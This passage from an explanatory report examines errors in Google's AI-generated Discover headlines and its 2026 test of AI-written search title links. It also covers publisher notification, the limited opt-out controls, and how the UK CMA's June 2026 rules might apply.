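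The older method might have done no better. If it had cut PC Gamer's headline at the colon, the title would have been "Child labor is unbeatable".

**The Qi2 charger.** Qi2 is a wireless charging standard, and Pixels are Google's phones. 9to5Google's *Don’t buy a Qi2 25W wireless charger hoping for faster speeds* argues that the 25-watt chargers reach full speed for only a few minutes before heat slows them down. It discusses two current phones, the Pixel 10 and Pixel 10 Pro XL, and doesn't mention older Pixels. 9to5Google later called Google's headline "simply false".

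The headline misdescribed that article, though its claim about phones was true. Android Authority's *Don't buy a new Qi2 charger if you have these Pixel phones* (2025) reported the same problem on 25 November, a week before Hollister published his examples. It found that a Pixel 9 Pro drew 8 or 9 watts from older chargers but only about 3.5 from new Qi2 ones, and that several earlier Pixels showed a similar cap.

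The most likely explanation is that Google's system treated the two articles as one topic and took its headline from Android Authority's findings. That would support Google's claim that the headlines draw on several sites. It would also show a drawback of combining sources, because a reader who tapped the picture would not have found the fact stated in the headline.

### Errors that may begin before the writing

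Several other Discover headlines appear to mix up different stories. Hollister found one about 3D technology from Leia that linked to an article about another company, Visual Semiconductor. Another was supposedly about a graphics chip maker but linked to a story about a memory chip maker. 9to5Google reports that an article on an Anker power bank got a headline about a different product.

Before a language model can write a headline for a topic, another process has to decide which articles belong to that topic. If that process groups two unrelated stories, the model can summarise them accurately and still produce a headline that is wrong for the linked article. To a reader, this looks the same as the model making something up. Search title links don't need this grouping step because each one describes a single page.

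Other mistakes look more like bad writing or bad judgement. Discover put "Free GPU & Amazon Scams" above an article about a customer who cancelled an order for a graphics card and received it anyway, although 9to5Google found nothing in the article about scams. "AMD GPU tops Nvidia" implied that AMD had overtaken Nvidia, based on one week's sales at one German shop. "How Microsoft's developers are using AI" became "Microsoft developers using AI", which replaces the promise of an explanation with a widely known fact. In January 2026, Discover also presented a handheld games console as new when it had gone on sale in 2024.

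Hollister thought some of Google's headlines, such as "Origami model wins prize" and "Hyundai, Kia gain share", were accurate but duller than the originals. By January he was seeing fewer extreme examples of bad headlines, partly because Google had relaxed the word limit and was showing more articles under their own headlines.

### How often generated headlines are wrong

These examples show that Google's AI headlines could be badly wrong, but not how often, because journalists collect the worst ones and leave out the accurate ones. None of the reports counts errors in a random sample of Discover cards.

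Columbia Journalism Review cites an April 2026 New York Times report that one in ten answers in Google's AI Overviews was incorrect, which at Google's scale means hundreds of thousands of errors an hour. That rate can't be applied to headlines, because the tasks differ. An AI Overview answers a question, so it can be wrong because it relied on a bad source, even if it summarised that source faithfully. A headline has to be faithful to a text that Google already has, which sounds easier, but it has only a few words and no room for qualifications. The error rate of Google's undisclosed title system could be higher or lower.

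To properly measure how often Discover headlines are wrong, researchers would have to sample cards at random and have people compare each headline with the article it links to. They would first have to decide which articles count as the source. "Qi2 slows older Pixels" is an error if only 9to5Google's article counts, but roughly correct if Android Authority's does too, so this decision could change the error rate considerably.

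By October 2026, Google's guidance told site owners to fact-check AI-generated content, including titles, by hand before publishing it (Southern, 2026, *Google Tells Sites To Fact-Check AI Content Before Publishing*). Neither of Google's statements about Discover mentions a person checking the headlines.

### What carries over from Discover to Search

Discover headlines have to interest people who weren't looking for anything, while the Search test aimed to match titles to what people had typed. These aims tend to cause different mistakes. News does well in a feed, which may be why Discover headlines used "revealed", "arrives" and "debut" for stories in which nothing new had happened. Query matching is more likely to produce a title that repeats the searcher's words and hides the main point.

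Google said that its Discover headlines combined information from several sites, but that it generated the Copilot title in Search from the article's text. A model should confuse two companies or two chargers much less often when it works from only one page, though it could still drop a "not" or present a forecast as a fact.

The reporting is consistent with this. Hollister, who covered both systems, found the Search titles tame by comparison, and neither of the two known examples contains an outright invention like "Steam Machine price revealed". But two examples are weak evidence that the Search system was more accurate. Even if one title in twenty contained an invention, two titles picked at random would both be free of inventions about 90% of the time.

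### Whether Search would follow Discover

When news of the Search test broke in March 2026, Search Engine Journal argued that Google was making "the same opening move" as it had with Discover. Google had called the Discover test "small", and by the site's count it became a feature in about a month. Google called the Search test "small and narrow". This mattered to publishers because an analysis of more than 400 of them had found that Discover's share of their Google traffic rose from 37% to roughly 68%. If AI headlines spread to Search, publishers could lose control of how their headlines are worded in both places.

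The precedent does suggest that publishers can't take the words "small experiment" as reassurance. Hollister did so in December and was wrong within two months.

The Discover test is a much weaker basis for predicting whether another small test will become a feature. "Small" describes nearly any of Google's live experiments, including the many it abandons. People remember the Discover test because it became a feature, while a test that Google quietly dropped would leave nothing to compare, so this one success can't show how often small tests succeed.

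Google's statements about Discover and Search also differed more than their shared adjective suggests. In her December statement about Discover, De Leon didn't rule anything out. For Search, she said that any launch would not use a generative model, and in April Google said that it had no plans to roll the feature out. That could change, but Google had made no such denial about Discover.

Google would also find a launch in Search harder to explain, because a title link names a particular page. In Discover, it could say that the headline was for a topic rather than for any one article.

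The timing so far counts against the prediction. Discover's headlines went from experiment to feature in seven weeks, but as of early December 2026, more than eight months after Google confirmed the Search test in March, nobody appears to have reported a launch in Search.

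## Disclosure and publisher control

A publisher whose title Google has changed may want to be notified, to have some influence over the wording, or to be able to refuse the change. Google currently grants only influence, as it did before the March 2026 test, but that influence is weaker when a language model writes the title.

### Notice of a changed title

Google doesn't mark changed titles on its results page, whichever method produced them. Search Engine Journal reported that none of the altered titles in the 2026 test carried a disclosure, and that publishers have no tool for finding such changes. Publishers have to search for their own articles and compare the wording.

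This worked fairly well for the 2021 system, because a page's title rarely depended on the query. Owners still had to check more than one device. Zyppy's *10 Ways To Stop Google Rewriting Your Title Tags*, a guide from about 2022, warns that a title can appear in full on a phone but with a different meaning on a desktop.

Checking search results by hand is a nearly useless way to detect a live traffic experiment. If Google had shown the new titles to a fixed 1% of users, an editor would have had a one in a hundred chance of being in that group, and an editor outside it could have searched all day without seeing an altered title.

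Google could notify publishers privately when it changes their titles. In June 2026, it announced in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* that it was adding figures to Search Console, its tool for site owners, showing which of their pages appear in AI answers and in which countries. A list of altered titles would fit beside those figures, but Google didn't announce one.

A label for readers is harder to design. Most outside studies found that well over half of title links differ from the title element, often only because Google dropped the site's name. If Google labelled every changed title, the label would appear on most results and people would soon ignore it. A label only for wording composed by a language model would be more informative. It would also have shown whether the Cluely title was part of the AI test.

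### Who gets the blame

An altered title appears under the publication's name, so readers have no reason to think anyone else wrote it. Louisa Frahm, SEO director at ESPN, wrote on LinkedIn that if Google alters a headline and misrepresents the facts, "long-term audience trust will be compromised". Jessie Willms of the newsletter *WTF Is SEO?* told Columbia Journalism Review that changed headlines are extremely frustrating for journalists because "there are already so many reasons why people don't trust news organizations". Her co-founder Shelby Blackley, who manages newsroom SEO at The Athletic, said of Google's broader treatment of news, "It feels almost like all control is being taken away."

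Frahm's warning about trust applies to titles that get the facts wrong. Sean Hollister of The Verge objected to the practice itself, comparing Google to a bookshop that tears the covers off its books and changes their titles. The comparison is a little unfair, because Google doesn't change the article and anyone who clicks will see the original headline, though people who scroll past see only Google's version.

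Nobody seems to have tested whether readers blame the publication for a misleading title that Google wrote. The fear is plausible, and researchers could test it by showing people the same misleading title with and without a label, then asking who they think wrote it and how much they trust the site.

The complaint that publishers get blamed for Google's wording remains valid even though automated titles are long established, as Google reminded Columbia Journalism Review. Readers could have been attributing Google's words to publishers for years. Automated titles do help pages whose own titles are missing or useless, but Google can repair a title that reads "Home" without also replacing an editor's finished headline.

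### What an owner can influence

Google tells site owners that they can "indicate" their "preferences" for a title link. It advises them to:

- give every page its own short, descriptive title element
- avoid repeating keywords
- keep the site's name brief and separate it from the rest with a hyphen, colon or vertical bar
- make the main heading stand out from the other text on the page, for example by using larger type

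A corrected title can take days or weeks to appear. That delay is tolerable for a shop's product page, but the news in the *Harbour Gazette*'s swimming pool story could be old by then.

Search Engine Roundtable's *Changes To Some Of The Google Search Help Documentation* reported on 1 November 2022 that Google had renamed this guidance from "Control your title links in search results" to "Influencing your title links in ..." without announcing the change. The other edits the site noticed on the page only shortened or expanded existing advice, so site owners don't appear to have lost any control, and the new name is more accurate.

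SEO specialists often recommend using the same wording for the title element and the H1. Zyppy found that Google changed matching titles less, often by a wide margin, probably for two reasons. A matching heading gives Google's software no sign that the title element is out of date or inaccurate, and if Google does replace the title element with the H1, the words stay the same.

Researchers who compare only the wording can't detect that kind of replacement, which also makes the advice look more effective than it is. This hardly matters to the site owner, who still gets the wording they wanted. But the finding is a correlation, and sites that match their titles may also write better titles.

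Zyppy recommends round brackets over square ones because Google changed 61.9% of titles containing round brackets and 77.6% of those containing square ones. However, the rate for round brackets is almost identical to the rate for all the titles in the study, which suggests that adding them does not make a rewrite less likely. Zyppy also recommends titles of 51 to 60 characters, the range in which it found the fewest rewrites.

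To make its search title match its on-page headline, the *Gazette* would have to drop the headline "After 61 years, time for one last length" or use it in search results, where few people would understand it. It might also need to change the og:title, because Google now lists that as a source.

Matching the title to the H1 would also do much less to restrain a language model. If the *Gazette* moved its line about one last length into a subheading, a model reading the page could still build a title from it, as Google's apparently did with the Copilot article's subheading. Site owners have even less control when Google aims to fit titles to queries, because a well-written title with a matching H1 may still suit a particular search poorly. Editors can influence a generated title through the words they put on the page, but they can't know which words the model will use.

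### What an owner can refuse

Google's guidance includes no way to opt out of title changes. The company describes the process as "completely automated" and says it can't manually change title links for individual sites. Other controls a site owner might try either don't affect the title or remove much more than the title.

| Step | What it does | Effect on the title link |
|---|---|---|
| Block Google from reading the page | Google may still list the page if other sites link to it | Google takes the title from elsewhere, such as the text of those links |
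| Add a "noindex" rule | Google leaves the page out of its results | There is no title link |
| Opt out of AI features in Search Console | The site disappears from AI Overviews and similar features | None that Google has announced |

Blocking Google from reading a page can make the problem worse, because the software loses access to the title the owner wants it to show. The noindex rule prevents a misleading title only by removing the page from Google's search results.

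A full opt-out is reasonable to oppose because sites with deceptive or keyword-stuffed titles would want to use it, and a university that opted out in 2020 might still have that year's admissions criteria in its title. A narrower option, which Google also hasn't offered, would avoid most of these problems. Site owners could refuse wording composed by a language model but still let Google select text from the page, so Google could correct the university's date using the page's heading.

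### The June 2026 opt-out

Google announced a new opt-out in June 2026, but it covers AI features rather than headlines. Site owners can use a setting in Search Console to keep their sites out of AI Overviews, AI Mode (Google's chatbot-style search) and AI Overviews in Discover. PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews* describes the setting as a choice between including and excluding the site, with inclusion as the default. Google began with some site owners in the UK and said it would extend the control worldwide after testing.

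The setting doesn't appear to cover title links in ordinary results. Google doesn't mention them in the announcement, and 9to5Google reported that sites which opt out still appear in regular Search and the Discover feed. Google introduces its list of AI features with the word "like", so it could add others. But it says the control determines whether a site appears in AI responses and helps "ground" them, meaning the model bases its answer on the site's text. The term "AI responses" wouldn't normally include ordinary title links.

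The boundary is less clear where old and new features overlap. Search Engine Journal noted that Google's help page doesn't explain what happens to a traditional feature, such as a box of top news stories, when it appears inside an AI Overview. Discover's AI headlines are similarly unclear because tapping one opens an AI summary. Opting out might remove a site from both the summary and the headline above it, but Google's announcement covers only AI Overviews.

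### What the UK regulator requires

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, imposed two sets of rules on Google's search business in June 2026. The CMA doesn't mention titles or headlines in the rules for publishers' content or in its notes on how it interprets either set, but some of the wording could still affect them.

Under the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, Google must let publishers withhold their content from the training and grounding of its generative AI. The rules apply to what people in the UK see. They took effect on 3 December 2026, but Google has until 3 March 2027 to let publishers make this choice for individual pages.

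The notice defines the AI features in Search as those that depend on generative AI, which could include a title link written by a language model. But in its *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*, the CMA says it expects the controls to cover services that produce "a substantial amount of generative output". It hasn't explained how it would count AI-written titles, which are only a few words each but might be substantial when added up across millions of search results.

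The CMA's attribution rule wouldn't help much even if it applied. The rule requires Google to credit publishers' content clearly and accurately in AI features and give people a way to reach it. Publishers usually complain that Google uses their work without enough credit, whereas a bad title link credits them with words they didn't write. Some publishers asked for a process to correct misattributed content. The CMA rejected this as too onerous in its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), because Google might have to act on complaints from a significant fraction of the several billion websites in its index.

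One rule gives ordinary titles some indirect protection. Google must not make a site's ordinary results less attractive to click because the site has opted out of AI features. Deliberately giving such sites worse titles would presumably break that rule, but changing every site's titles wouldn't.

The second set of rules, on fair ranking, covers the "ranking and presentation" of ordinary results, including those in Discover, according to the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement*. It doesn't cover tests Google runs before deciding whether to launch, as long as they are limited to a small share of UK search traffic. Google had asked the regulator to exclude its live traffic experiments, according to the CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026). These rules would probably not apply if Google repeated the March test on a similarly small scale in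 the UK.

A full launch would be harder to exclude, since a title is part of how a result is presented. Publishers might still get no warning, because Google must give 15 or 30 business days' notice only of "material changes", which the CMA defines by their effect on ranking. New titles could leave the order of results unchanged, as Google said its 2021 change did.

### Google's advice to check AI-written titles

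On 1 October 2026, Google strengthened its advice to sites that publish AI-written material. Rijo (2026), in *Google tells sites to manually factcheck all AI content before publishing*, quotes the new sentence: "It is critical to manually factcheck and review all AI-generated content". The review covers title elements, page descriptions, structured data and the alt text of images. Google's general advice on accuracy already mentioned title elements, but the explicit call for a person to check them is new. Google explains that generative models predict likely words rather than retrieve facts. It didn't announce any change to ranking.

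John Mueller of Google had given similar advice in January 2023. He thought AI could provide inspiration for titles but strongly discouraged site owners from following it blindly, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's John Mueller On Using AI & ChatGPT For Title Tag Ideas* (2023). "You know your audience much better than any tool," he told them. Editors could have made the same argument to Google about its AI-written headlines in March 2026.

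Google's October advice applies to website owners and came more than six months after Google confirmed the test, so the test didn't break it. The risks also differ somewhat. Rijo points out that Google's description of models fits a chatbot working from memory better than a system that reads web pages before writing, as Google's title model did.

Checking titles is also much easier for a publisher than for Google. The *Gazette*'s editor has to approve one title element before the article goes online, while Google might compose a different title for every query, with no time for a person to read it first. Checking every title by hand would be impractical, but Google could have asked people to review a sample or used software to reject titles that the article didn't support. Google hasn't described either kind of check in its public statements about the test.
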